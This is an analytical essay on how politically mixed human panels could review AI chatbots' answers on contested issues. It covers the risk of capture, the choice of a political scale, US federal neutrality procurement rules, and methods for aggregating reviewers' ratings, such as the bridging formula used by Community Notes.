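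Abortion was an exception. In 101 abortion cases, Republican appointees voted for the pro-choice side 49% of the time and Democratic appointees 70%, and Sunstein and colleagues found that the politics of the other judges on the panel did not sway their votes. The researchers suggest that judges' convictions on abortion are too firm for such pressure to change. A lone pro-life reviewer would probably neither give in to the other reviewers nor persuade them about whether a chatbot should defend legal abortion.

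### Political opponents on Wikipedia

Writing Wikipedia articles together is closer to drafting a chatbot's answers than judging a lawsuit is. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied about 230,000 English-language Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They inferred editors' politics from how much text each had added to articles on American conservatism and on American liberalism. A program developed by Wikipedia's parent organization graded the articles on a six-step scale, from a bare "stub" to a "featured" article.

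Articles whose editors were more politically divided had higher grades, even after the researchers controlled for article length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. The relationship was strongest for politics, where one extra unit of division multiplied the odds of a higher grade by almost 19. But a full unit is a large difference, since the division among all editors of political articles was only 0.04 units. If the analysis used the same scale, an increase of 0.04 units would raise the odds by about 12%.

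Division might help by changing how editors argue. On the pages where editors discuss their work, divided teams argued at greater length but had fewer hostile outbursts. They concentrated on a narrower range of subjects and described them in more varied terms. They also appealed more often to Wikipedia's written policies, such as the requirement for a neutral point of view.

The study has serious limits. Editors chose their articles, so a good article may have attracted both sides instead of resulting from their cooperation. The estimates of editors' politics had a correlation of only 0.35 with what 28 editors said about themselves. The program graded articles only on features of the text, so it could give a high grade to a thorough article that liberals or conservatives would consider unfair.

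### What an AI panel would lack

Judges and Wikipedia editors have several advantages that reviewers hired by an AI developer usually do not.

| | Appeals judges | Wikipedia editors | Typical AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standard | Laws and Supreme Court rulings | Written policies | The developer's own rules, which it can rewrite |
| Published reasons | Signed opinions and dissents | Public discussions and past versions | Usually none |
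| Appeal | The full court or the Supreme Court | Other volunteers | The developer |
| Power over the result | One vote of three | Anyone can change the text | Advice |

The shared standard is the hardest of these to supply. If a developer's rules require the model to state each side's case as its defenders would, a pro-life reviewer can act as a whistleblower by pointing to a paragraph that breaks the rule. But the reviewer has no such standard to cite when the dispute is over whether the rule is right. A developer could supply the rest fairly easily by publishing reviewers' reasons and letting reviewers appeal to someone outside the company.

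### Five steps to a harmless panel

Suppose a developer has already decided how its chatbot will discuss abortion and wants a politically mixed panel to approve.

A developer could interview a dozen pro-life and a dozen pro-choice candidates and appoint the ones who like its draft. Every member would sincerely hold the position they were appointed to represent. The developer could also get this result without bad intentions, by looking for people who seem "constructive".

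The developer could limit the panel's influence by controlling its agenda. It might ask the panel to choose between two wordings but never whether the model should take a side. Or it might not consult the panel until a week before release, when any large change would delay the product.

It could also withhold drafts and test results, much as a presidential commission withheld documents from Matthew Dunlap, one of its own members.

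Fees put a subtler pressure on panel members. A fee that is trivial to the developer may matter a lot to an academic or a small think tank, and a member who wants another year's contract has a reason to raise only the most serious objections. Even Meta's Oversight Board, which has an irrevocable trust, eventually needed more money from the company. But unpaid panels favor people with private means or an employer with an interest in the outcome.

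Finally, the developer could ignore the panel's advice. If confidentiality agreements keep members quiet, the developer could announce that it consulted people from across the political spectrum, and no member could say publicly that most of them had objected.

Each step can have an innocent explanation, such as a deadline or a trade secret, but the effects multiply. If each of the five steps removed half of the remaining serious objections, only about 3% would affect the chatbot.

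### Capture by a party or a government

A political party or movement could also capture one side of the panel, so that members on that side follow its positions instead of using their own judgment. Letting outside groups nominate members protects the panel from capture by the developer but increases this risk.

A faction can also capture a body that has no sponsor. Nationalist administrators controlled the Croatian-language Wikipedia for years and used it to spread a far-right version of history. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) compares it with the Serbian-language Wikipedia, which avoided capture. Political division among the Serbian site's editors may have helped protect it, and a mixed panel is similarly harder for one party to take over.

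A government can threaten a company with an investigation, or delay a contract or a merger, until the company appoints a reviewer the government likes. That reviewer may be honest and never take an instruction, because the government has already influenced the panel through the appointment.

Outsiders often disagree about which kind of capture they are seeing, for example when a BBC adviser accused the broadcaster of ignoring its own standards.

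### The adviser whose memo shook the BBC

After a review in 2021, the BBC added outside advisers to the committee that oversees its editorial standards. Four members of the BBC's board made the committee's decisions, and the advisers could only advise. Michael Prescott, a former political journalist, and Caroline Daniel, formerly of the Financial Times, were two of the advisers. Both described the work to members of Parliament in November 2025 (Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025).

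In January 2025 the standards committee discussed an internal report on the BBC's coverage of the US election. The journalist David Grossman, who wrote the report, had noticed that a *Panorama* documentary joined two separate parts of Donald Trump's speech of January 6, 2021, making him seem to call directly for violence. In May, BBC executives replied in writing that they saw no problem with the program.

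Prescott left the committee that summer and later sent the board a 19-page memo about this and other failings. When he thought the board was not taking it seriously enough, he sent it to the media regulator Ofcom and the government's culture department. About six days later it appeared in The Telegraph, a conservative newspaper. Prescott denies leaking it.

Tim Davie, the head of the BBC, and Deborah Turness, its head of news, resigned in November. The BBC apologized for the edit, but Trump sued (for $5 billion, according to the trade publication IBC). Matt Brittin had replaced Davie by June 2026 (Prolific North, 2026, *Death by a thousand cuts*), and the BBC appointed a new head of news in October (Tobitt, 2026, *Ex-Panorama editor Rachel Jupp named next BBC News boss*).

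Prescott told the MPs that he had no party motive and would have complained just as much about unfairness to Kamala Harris. He thought the BBC dealt with individual mistakes but would not look for their causes. Daniel, who had attended the same committee, thought the BBC took impartiality very seriously and called the memo a personal account. Prescott conceded that he had left out Grossman's praise for the election coverage because he meant the memo as a call to action.

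Critics on the left saw political interference. *BBC governance needs urgent and radical reform*, by the campaign group Media Reform Coalition, cited reports that Prescott was a friend of Robbie Gibb, a board member and former adviser to a Conservative prime minister, and that Gibb had been instrumental in appointing him. Prescott said he had answered a public advertisement and was "no ideological soulmate" of Gibb.

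The BBC's own review supported part of Prescott's case. It found that executives had not acted "quickly or decisively enough" on the edit, according to Youngs and Glynn in *BBC overhauls editorial committee after Trump speech row*. The BBC's chairman and head of news lost their seats on the standards committee. Gibb kept his, although The Guardian had reported that the changes would dilute his influence. A separate BBC review found that the edit was the main unresolved issue in the memo and that the BBC had acted on the others.

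Some of the disagreement may have come from poor communication, since advisers who aren't told about changes will naturally assume there were none. The JC reported that board member Caroline Thomson told MPs that the BBC had done a lot to reform its Arabic service but that nobody had told the standards committee or the board.

Prescott's criticism was most effective where the BBC had a clear rule. Its guidelines forbid editing that gives a "materially misleading impression", and the BBC eventually accepted that the edit had misled viewers. No rule could settle whether a tough program about Trump called for an equally tough one about Harris, and people still disagree about that. Even the dispute over the edit was resolved only after a leak. If the BBC had been required to publish its advisers' objections and its replies, it might have had to defend the edit months earlier, with much less damage.

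### The ombudsman CBS's new owner promised

The CBS case began in July 2025, when the film company Skydance needed approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to take over Paramount, which owned CBS. Earlier that month, Paramount had agreed to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit in which Trump accused CBS News of deceptively editing an interview with Harris. Skydance then promised the FCC that the merged company would have an ombudsman for at least two years to evaluate complaints of bias at CBS. The FCC approved the deal two days later by two votes to one.

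Brendan Carr, the FCC's Republican chairman, welcomed the promise, arguing that Americans no longer trusted the national news media to be fair. Anna Gomez, the Democrat who voted against the deal, said the government was imposing controls on a newsroom's editorial judgment.

In September, Paramount gave the job to Kenneth Weinstein, a former head of the conservative Hudson Institute whom Trump had nominated as ambassador to Japan. Paramount praised his integrity and judgment. Critics said he had little journalism experience and was close to the administration that CBS had to cover.

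Appointing an ombudsman is reasonable, and many news organizations have done it voluntarily. A conservative might also notice slanted stories that CBS's staff had missed. But Skydance promised this ombudsman to a regulator whose approval it needed, while the U.S. president was openly hostile to CBS, so even a fair ruling in a conservative's favor would look like a concession made to win approval. Under Skydance's promise, the ombudsman would report to Paramount's president and did not have to publish findings, so viewers had no good way to judge the work.

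AI developers could face similar pressure, since the White House already demands neutral AI from its contractors. A developer that appoints conservative reviewers just before bidding for a federal contract will struggle to convince anyone that it wanted their advice. It would do better to set up its panel when it needs nothing from the government, with members officials had no part in choosing.

### How to tell whether a panel has influence

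Outsiders cannot read a developer's mind, but they can ask questions with checkable answers.

| Question | Encouraging answer | How a developer could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes members? | Outside groups or a lottery, with fixed terms | Not renewing the terms of critics |
| Who pays? | The developer, years in advance and whatever the verdicts | Offering agreeable members other paid work |
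| Can members publish dissents? | Yes, in their own words | Publishing only its own summary |
| Must the developer answer? | Yes, in public and by a deadline | Promising to "take the advice into account" |
| How often did advice change a result? | The developer keeps drafts from before and after each review | Accepting only minor suggestions |

The BBC and CBS both made poor provision for their reviewers to publish their views. As a BBC adviser, Prescott had no official way to tell the public what he thought. Skydance promised only that the CBS ombudsman would evaluate complaints.

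The last question is the most important and the hardest to answer well. A developer could accept 90 of a panel's 100 suggestions, all about wording, and still reject every objection to the underlying policy. The acceptance rate should therefore distinguish changes to single answers from changes to the rules. It should also show whether the developer accepts advice from conservatives and progressives at similar rates, though a difference might mean only that one side gave better advice.

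A panel may have influence even if few of its suggestions are accepted, because a count of accepted suggestions misses the changes designers make before review. Designers who know that a pro-life reviewer will read their draft may remove a loaded phrase first. Judges may similarly moderate a ruling to avoid a dissent.

A developer could measure a mixed panel's influence by copying the courts' random assignment. It would tell some randomly chosen teams of designers that a politically mixed panel will review their draft answers, and tell the others that only company staff will. Liberals and conservatives from outside the company would then rate the finished answers without knowing who had reviewed them. If a reasonably large trial found no difference in the ratings between the two groups, the developer would have little reason to claim that its panel matters.

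## Who decides what counts as the political spectrum?

When a trial asks liberals and conservatives to rate a chatbot's answers, someone has to decide who belongs in each group. The same is true of any politically balanced panel. There is no natural scale for this, and a panel that is balanced on one scale can be lopsided on another, so whoever picks the scale has some power over the verdict. The U.S. federal government has claimed part of that power through its rules for buying AI.

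### Six reviewers and the death penalty

Suppose an AI developer appoints three Democrats and three Republicans to review how its chatbot discusses the death penalty. All three Republicans and two of the Democrats support the death penalty, so the panel is balanced by party but splits five to one on the subject of the review. If the five supporters find the chatbot's arguments for abolition sentimental and want them cut back, only one reviewer is likely to object.

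A panel with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats can easily be lopsided on a particular issue. If 80% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats supported the death penalty, and a developer picked three people at random from each party, only about 30% of panels would split three to three. About 23% would split five to one or be unanimous.

The developer could instead choose three supporters and three opponents, whatever their party. That panel would be balanced on one subject but might split five to one on immigration, so a chatbot that covers 20 contested subjects could need 20 panels.

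Two people can balance a panel on all 20 subjects at once if one always takes the conservative side and the other always takes the liberal side. But that panel would not represent a Catholic who opposes both abortion and the death penalty, or a libertarian who wants lower taxes and looser immigration rules. Even three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations of answers, and two consistent partisans cover only two of them.

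Giving each side equal seats is also a choice. On a question where 90% of the public agrees, a panel split three to three gives half its seats to the views of the other 10%. That is easier to justify if the reviewers only check whether an answer is fair to the minority than if they vote on what the model should say.

### What each scale leaves out

Developers and researchers have several scales to choose from, some for placing people and some for placing text.

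| Scale | Who sets the positions | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Party membership | The parties | Independents, and disputes inside each party |
| Self-described ideology | Each person | Differences in what people mean by "liberal" or "moderate" |
| Positions on single issues | Whoever lists the issues | How much each issue matters to the person |
| Political quizzes | The quiz's authors | Reasons, and views the questions don't cover |
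| Likeness to the language of Congress | Elected politicians | Slant that uses no partisan phrases |
| Readers' perceptions of slant | The people in the survey | Errors and omissions that readers don't notice |
| Panels of left, center and right raters | The firm that classifies the raters | Views outside the three groups |

Party membership is the easiest measure of political leaning to verify, which helps explain why lawmakers use it for commissions. Self-description also covers people who belong to no party. AllSides' *Spectrum News Blind Bias Surveys 2021* (2024), from a company that labels news outlets by political leaning, relied on participants to place themselves on a scale from left to right. But people may compare themselves with their neighbors, so a "moderate" in San Francisco may be to the left of a "liberal" in rural Oklahoma. Someone who wants a seat on a panel could also misstate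 their politics to get it.

Quizzes ask about policies instead of labels, but two quizzes can place the same respondent on opposite sides. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots on the 62-question Political Compass Test, which separates economic from social views, and a 16-question Pew Research Center quiz, which uses a single line. xAI's Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since earlier testing, but its Pew result was "establishment liberal". The researchers accept that such quizzes oversimplify, and a human reviewer with mixed views could easily get two different labels as well.

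*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, used the language of Congress as a political scale. Rozado took 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats in Congress use much more than Republicans, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans favor, such as "illegal immigrants". He then had AI models write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and calculated how far each model's use of the phrases was from each party's. All the conversational models were closer to the Democrats.

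The method has some support. When Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets, the results correlated at 0.80 with AllSides' ratings of the same outlets. But its neutral point is doubtful. A model that Rozado had deliberately trained to be right-wing used only slightly more Republican phrases than Democratic ones. Rozado suggests this may be because Democrats' phrases are more common in everyday English. If so, a model could look Democratic because it uses everyday English.

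Rozado also had an AI model label the policy recommendations as left, center or right, measured how positively the models wrote about 290 public figures, and gave the models three quizzes. Conversational models leaned left on these measures too, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on the phrases alone.

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let readers decide instead. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes their experiment, in which 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models, two at a time, on 30 political topics, making 180,126 evaluations, or about 18 each. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that participants saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models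 of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven, so the result doesn't reflect Republican opinion alone.

In one answer, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness", and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers considered the answer left-leaning. When the researchers told models to be neutral, readers found the answers less biased and of higher quality.

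Both studies found that most models lean left, but they differ on which lean most. Rozado ranked Grok as the second least biased conversational model and placed Google's Gemini 1.5 models among the most biased. In the survey, xAI's models had the second-strongest slant and Google's the weakest. The scales may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers tested different sets of models and a small Google model ranked as the least biased in Rozado's study. Still, a developer could honestly cite one study as evidence of its neutrality while a critic cited the other against it.

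### How AllSides and Ad Fontes choose their raters

AllSides and Ad Fontes Media have chosen panelists by political leaning for years, though to rate news rather than AI. AllSides rates outlets from −6 (left) to +6 (right). In its editorial reviews, panelists from the left, center and right discuss an outlet and then each score it. The company averages the scores within each group, then averages the three results, so that a larger group can't outvote the others. Reuters scored −0.8, which counts as center but is close to the "lean left" boundary at −1.

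Ad Fontes Media has at least one rater from each political group score every article or program. According to *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, 2026), the company assigns raters to these groups mainly by how they describe their own politics. It also asks for their positions on 23 subjects, has them take outside quizzes, and has them classify each other. If the three raters still disagree strongly about an article after comparing scores, the company sends it to a second balanced panel.

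Classifying each rater on several scales is a good idea that AI developers could copy, because it makes a convenient self-description easier to spot. But a politically balanced panel can still be unbalanced in other ways. Half of Ad Fontes' raters have a graduate degree, a much larger share than among American adults. If educated people of all parties share some assumptions, a panel like this could fail to notice those assumptions.

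Even some people in this business find three groups too few. Henry Brechter, the editor in chief of AllSides, says in CJR's *Bias Busters* (2025) that the company's current system is "too confined to the left/right binary". AllSides is building a tool to show every stance on a subject, perhaps up to ten, but Brechter isn't sure where to stop, since some stances are horrible.

### Voters who don't fit the line

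Political scientists have long known that politicians fit on a left-right line better than voters do. In 1964 Philip Converse compared candidates for Congress with the general public. He found that a candidate's position on one issue was a fairly good guide to their positions on others, but the connection was much weaker among ordinary people.

The line can still be useful despite Converse's results. In *Moderates* (2023), Anthony Fowler and colleagues found that many Americans who are neither consistently liberal nor consistently conservative have genuine views near the middle of it. Others have firm views that the line describes badly. The PARETO study, which the next section covers, found that views on some issues are almost unrelated to where people fall on the line.

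A panel of former officials and party activists will therefore look more neatly divided than a chatbot's users. Its members may also misjudge the voters they are supposed to speak for. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) found that state politicians of both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were, and Republicans overestimated the most. So a former Republican official could know the party's arguments well and still misjudge what would offend Republican voters.

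A two-party panel leaves out many people. More than 40% of Americans call themselves independents in Gallup's polls, although most of them lean toward one party. Socialists and libertarians are unlikely to get seats, and so are people who ignore politics, even though they use chatbots too. A panel could include at least some of these people by reserving seats for those who belong to neither main party, as California's redistricting commission does.

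An American political scale may not make sense in other countries. Germany's constitution abolished the death penalty, so a panel with three supporters and three opponents would give a German user an odd picture of the country's politics. Rozado warns that his American results may not apply elsewhere. Ad Fontes, which has rated more than 140 media sources from countries including Britain, Germany and Australia, judges each against its own country's politics.

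An AI developer can't copy that as easily, because the same model answers people everywhere. If it adopts a separate scale for each country, a question about the death penalty will get different answers in Texas and Berlin. Using one scale for everyone would avoid this, but an American company would probably choose the American one. Local panels make most sense for questions about local politics. For general moral questions, a developer could recruit reviewers from many countries without classifying them all as left or right.

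### Moving the midpoint

A panel with equal numbers from the left and right can still tilt if one side's members are more extreme. Suppose six reviewers rate a chatbot's answer about immigration on AllSides' scale. The two on the left think it leans slightly right and give it +1, the two in the center give it 0, and the two on the right give it −1, so the average is 0.

If people who want to end all immigration replaced the two reviewers on the right and rated the same answer −5, the three groups would average +1, 0 and −5. The overall score would be about −1.3, which AllSides would call "lean left", even though the answer hadn't changed and each side still had two seats. If the developer then edited the answer until the average returned to 0, it would be moving the model to the right to satisfy two people.

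The left could do the same, and each side has more reason to try it if it expects the other to. This is another risk of letting outside groups nominate reviewers, because a group that wants to shift the result has an incentive to nominate its least compromising candidate.

Politicians can also move the midpoint without anyone changing the panel. Ad Fontes defines its left-right categories by the policy positions of current US elected officials. As a simplified example, suppose one party's officials stand at −10 and the other's at +10, which puts the midpoint at 0. If the second party moves to +20, the midpoint becomes +5, and an article at 0 is now on the left. Otero and colleagues say that the spectrum shifts and that the middle is not necessarily the best place to be. A shifting midpoint is reasonable for a company that describes the news, but a developer that aimed its model at this midpoint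 would let politicians steer the model by becoming more extreme.

A developer can limit the problem by choosing reviewers whose positions are close to their side's average in a large public survey. It should also publish each side's ratings separately. If the right rated an answer −5 and the left rated it +1, readers could see the gap and ask whether the answer or the choice of reviewers caused it.

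### When one side is wrong about the facts

A panel of three reviewers who believe vaccines cause autism and three who don't would be balanced. But if a parent asked a chatbot about the link, an answer that gave each group a paragraph would mislead the parent, because research has found no link. This is false balance, which means treating a question as open when the evidence has settled it. Hall wrote for Forum AI that when the evidence is overwhelming, a model should be "decisive rather than hiding behind false balance".

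Ad Fontes deals with this by rating reliability separately from political bias. An article that balances far-left arguments with far-right ones can score in the middle for bias and still score low for reliability. Reviewers of AI answers could similarly judge whether an answer is true before they judge whether it is fair.

A developer that refuses to balance opposing views may lose some public acceptance. In a 2022 Pew poll that CJR cites, 76% of American adults said journalists should always strive to give every side equal coverage, but 44% of journalists agreed. Hall admitted to Harrison that readers may consider a wrong answer neutral or a right one slanted. He and his coauthors planned to test whether people see bias even in answers about clear facts.

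Somebody also has to decide which questions are factual, and the death penalty shows how hard that is. "Should the death penalty be abolished?" combines a question of values, whether murderers deserve to die, with a question of fact, whether executions deter murder. In 2012 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that existing studies could not answer the factual question. Someone who says that deterrence is unproven is therefore describing the evidence accurately, yet a supporter of executions may hear an argument for abolition.

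If the developer's staff decide which questions are open and which are settled, any slant they have enters one step earlier. On a politically balanced panel, one side could turn an established fact into an "open question" just by disputing it. Scientists are better placed to judge the evidence, but they and the companies that rely on them can treat a question as settled too soon. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made, and it stopped that May as the debate over the virus's origin revived.

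Sorting individual claims would be more sensible than sorting whole questions. Specialists could assess the claim about deterrence, and a politically mixed panel could assess how the answer handles what murderers deserve. Panel members should be able to challenge the specialists if they think the specialists have mistaken a value for a fact, but they should have to point to evidence. The developer should publish the exchange.

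### The government's definition of neutrality

The US government has begun to define ideological bias for the AI it buys. The Trump administration's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order issued on July 23, calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most "destructive" ideologies that can distort AI. The examples in the Federal Register (2025) text include a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. The text also says that the government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market but must not buy models that sacrifice truth to ideology.

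Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, turned the order into instructions for federal agencies in Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum, issued on December 11, sets out two principles for the language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not slanting answers in favor of "ideological dogmas". Developers also may not intentionally build partisan judgments into answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

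The memo gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Sellers must provide an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and how it performed in tests, guidance for users, and a way to report violations. For some uses, agencies can ask for more, such as the results of political bias tests and details of any changes the developer made to comply with foreign regulations. A seller that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

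Neither the order nor the memo explains how to measure ideological bias. Hall had already pointed out this gap in *AI's Political Architecture*, and agencies have since filled it in different ways.

The contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter dated May 8, is the most sweeping. A model's default answers may not promote or disadvantage "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Contractors must test for bias, and the department can withhold payment if they don't fix it. Read literally, the clause conflicts with its own demand for accuracy, because a model that says vaccines don't cause autism disadvantages a viewpoint. Officials will presumably read it more sensibly, but then they will have to decide which viewpoints count.

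The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, moved in the opposite direction. According to the law firm Baker Botts, an early draft of its contract clause named DEI as a forbidden dogma and let the government test models with benchmarks it would not disclose. The version that became mandatory on October 19 drops the ban on partisan judgments and requires only "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). But the government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time.

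The Pentagon then reminded its buyers, in a memo dated October 20, that the White House rules are mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the memo includes template contract language that each part of the military can adapt. Two federal offices could therefore buy the same model under different definitions of neutrality.

The best argument for the rules is that the government, as a customer, may specify what it buys. A public agency that serves people of all parties has good reason to avoid a chatbot that favors one of them. The survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also suggests that the problem is real. Hall thinks the government can and should set ground rules, and called the memo "a reasonable start", though he opposes letting officials rule on individual answers.

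Critics object mainly to the vague wording. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agrees that models need testing for bias. But she says in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that "ideological content" means different things to different people and could become an excuse for rejecting companies. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks GSA's final clause leaves less room for political abuse than earlier drafts did, but still enough for an official to pressure a company.

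Contractors worry that they can't meet the rules' requirements. One industry coalition said that companies selling access to other firms' models cannot generally "guarantee model neutrality" (quoted in Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). This concern is fair, since even the original developer may be unable to guarantee it.

The order's examples are also one-sided. Brookings notes that the order's account of ideological bias includes "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias", ideas mostly associated with the left. A standard that counts only left-leaning errors will push models to the right. A later president could use the same contracts against conservatives by replacing DEI with a list of conservative ideas.

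None of these rules requires a seller to use politically mixed reviewers, but a developer could include such a panel's findings in the bias tests it submits. If the panel considered an answer fair and a government test flagged it as ideological, the agency would have the final say over its own purchase. The developer could still leave the public model as its reviewers approved it and adjust only the version it sells to the government, since the memo allows for customers to add their own instructions to a model.

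## How should the verdicts of reviewers who disagree be combined?

A politically mixed panel will often split over an answer, so the developer needs a rule for combining opposed verdicts into one decision. The rule can matter as much as the choice of reviewers. Averaging and majority voting favor whichever side has more raters, so a group that is outnumbered on issue after issue can lose every time. Assessing each side's approval separately protects such a group better, but only if someone has recognized it as a side.

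### One set of ratings to test the rules on

The best data for comparing the rules come from PARETO, a dataset by Stray and colleagues. It covers 20 policy questions that divide Americans. Each question has ten prompts, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral questions to highly charged ones on either side. Each prompt got eight answers of about 150 words, for a total of 1,600 answers. Five of the eight were the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. GPT also wrote one answer for each side and one balanced answer.

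The 7,434 participants each stated their own position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each. Strong disagreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" counted as 0, and strong agreement as 1. These are some of the averages across all 20 issues:

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
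| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Plain agreement counted as 0.75, so even the balanced answers won only mild approval. But they won it from both sides.

### Averaging and majority voting

Suppose a developer uses whichever kind of answer has the highest average rating, and its raters respond like those in the table. If half of them are liberals, the balanced answer wins with an average of 0.685, ahead of GPT's default at 0.66 and both one-sided answers at 0.61.

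The result changes if the developer recruits enough liberals. If L is the liberal share of raters, the balanced answer averages 0.68 + 0.01L and GPT's default averages 0.60 + 0.12L, so the default overtakes the balanced answer once liberals exceed about 73%. The liberal-stance answer averages 0.47 + 0.28L, so it overtakes the balanced answer at about 78% and GPT's default at about 81%. Likewise, the conservative-stance answer beats the balanced one once conservatives exceed about 78%.

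These thresholds come from rounded averages over 20 issues and would differ for any single issue. More importantly, the majority gains little from getting its preferred answer. With 80% liberals, replacing the balanced answer with the liberal one raises the overall average by less than 0.01 but cuts conservatives' approval by 0.21.

A developer that takes the first raters to sign up could end up with far too few conservatives. Stray and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that finds paid survey participants. They filled their places for liberals and moderates within a few days, then raised the pay from $2.25 to $3.00 to attract enough conservatives.

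The simplest remedy is to average each side separately and give the two results equal weight, much as AllSides does with its left, center and right raters. Recruiting extra liberals then makes no difference, though it still matters which liberals the developer recruits. But with equal weighting, one side's enthusiasm can outweigh the other's dislike. An answer that scored 0.95 with liberals and 0.45 with conservatives would average 0.70 and beat the balanced answer.

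Majority voting is harsher on a minority. If everyone voted for the kind of answer their side liked best, the liberal-stance answer would win once liberals made up 51% of the raters. Real people don't vote so uniformly, but a group that is always outnumbered can still have no effect on any result.

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, also distinguish between majority voting, which can eliminate a minority's judgments, and averaging, which can dilute them. They link such methods to models that wrongly label posts in African American English as toxic, or that fail to recognize homophobic posts as hate speech. The annotators who understand a dialect best may be a small minority, so a majority vote can discard the most informed judgments.

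### A veto for each side

The developer could instead let each side veto any answer it finds unacceptable. If each side vetoed every answer it scored below 0.5, this would rule out the two one-sided answers in the table. The balanced answer and all the default answers would remain, so the developer would need a second rule to choose among them. If the threshold were 0.65, only the balanced answer would remain, and if it were 0.70, none would.

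A veto strongly protects a persistent minority from answers it hates, but it can't get the minority an answer it likes. It also rewards stubbornness, because a deadlock leaves the existing policy in place, as happens at the Federal Election Commission.

Only groups recognized as a side can have a veto, which leaves out libertarians, for example. Giving groups like these a veto too would be fairer, but the panel would then agree on very little. A veto therefore makes more sense for a few basic rules, such as when a model may refuse to discuss an issue, than for thousands of individual answers.

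### How Community Notes calculates agreement

Community Notes avoids the problem of choosing the sides in advance. Its bridging method, which favors notes that win approval from people who usually disagree, works out from past ratings who those people are. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the formula while working at Twitter, as X was then called. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The model predicts each rating like this:

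**predicted rating = overall mean + rater tendency + note quality + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)**

- The overall mean reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- The rater tendency is positive for a lenient rater and negative for a strict one.
- The note quality is the helpfulness that remains after the model has accounted for the other terms. This number decides whether X shows the note.
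- The two viewpoints are positions on a scale with zero in the middle. If the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. If they are on opposite sides, it goes down.

In an example with invented numbers, the overall mean is 0.2, and two raters of average leniency have viewpoints of +0.8 and −0.8. A partisan note has a quality of 0.1 and a viewpoint of +0.6. The model predicts a rating of 0.2 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.48 = 0.78 from the first rater and −0.18 ("not helpful") from the second. Another note has a quality of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0, so the model predicts 0.7 from both raters.

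X shows a note if its quality is at least 0.40, so only the second note would appear. In the 2022 version, the model labeled a note "not helpful" if its quality was −0.08 or less, and notes in between needed more ratings. The model considered only notes with at least five ratings, and only raters who had rated at least ten notes.

The software estimates the qualities and viewpoints from the ratings alone, choosing the values that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of the overall mean, each tendency and each quality, but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint. Explaining a high rating by viewpoint therefore adds a smaller penalty than explaining it by quality. If all of a note's supporters are on one side, the model attributes their support to shared viewpoint and keeps the quality low, even if there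 are thousands of them. The quality rises only when people with different viewpoints all find the note helpful.

### Why the scale comes from votes

Twitter did not know its raters' politics and learned their viewpoints from their votes. This meant that it didn't have to ask, and that raters could not get extra influence just by misdescribing themselves. The method also works in countries where "liberal" and "conservative" mean something else.

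An AI developer could apply the same formula to ratings of chatbot answers, but only with many raters. Wojcik and colleagues had 124,241 ratings from 3,261 people, even after dropping the least active raters. Ten panelists who each judged 50 answers would produce 500 ratings, probably too few to estimate the viewpoints reliably. A developer with a small panel would do better to ask members about their positions directly.

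A less obvious drawback of the learned scale is that it captures only the main division among the raters. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and gave every rater and note a position on a second scale. Adding the second scale reduced the prediction error by 6%, while adding a third barely reduced it further. They interpret the first scale as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and the mainstream media.

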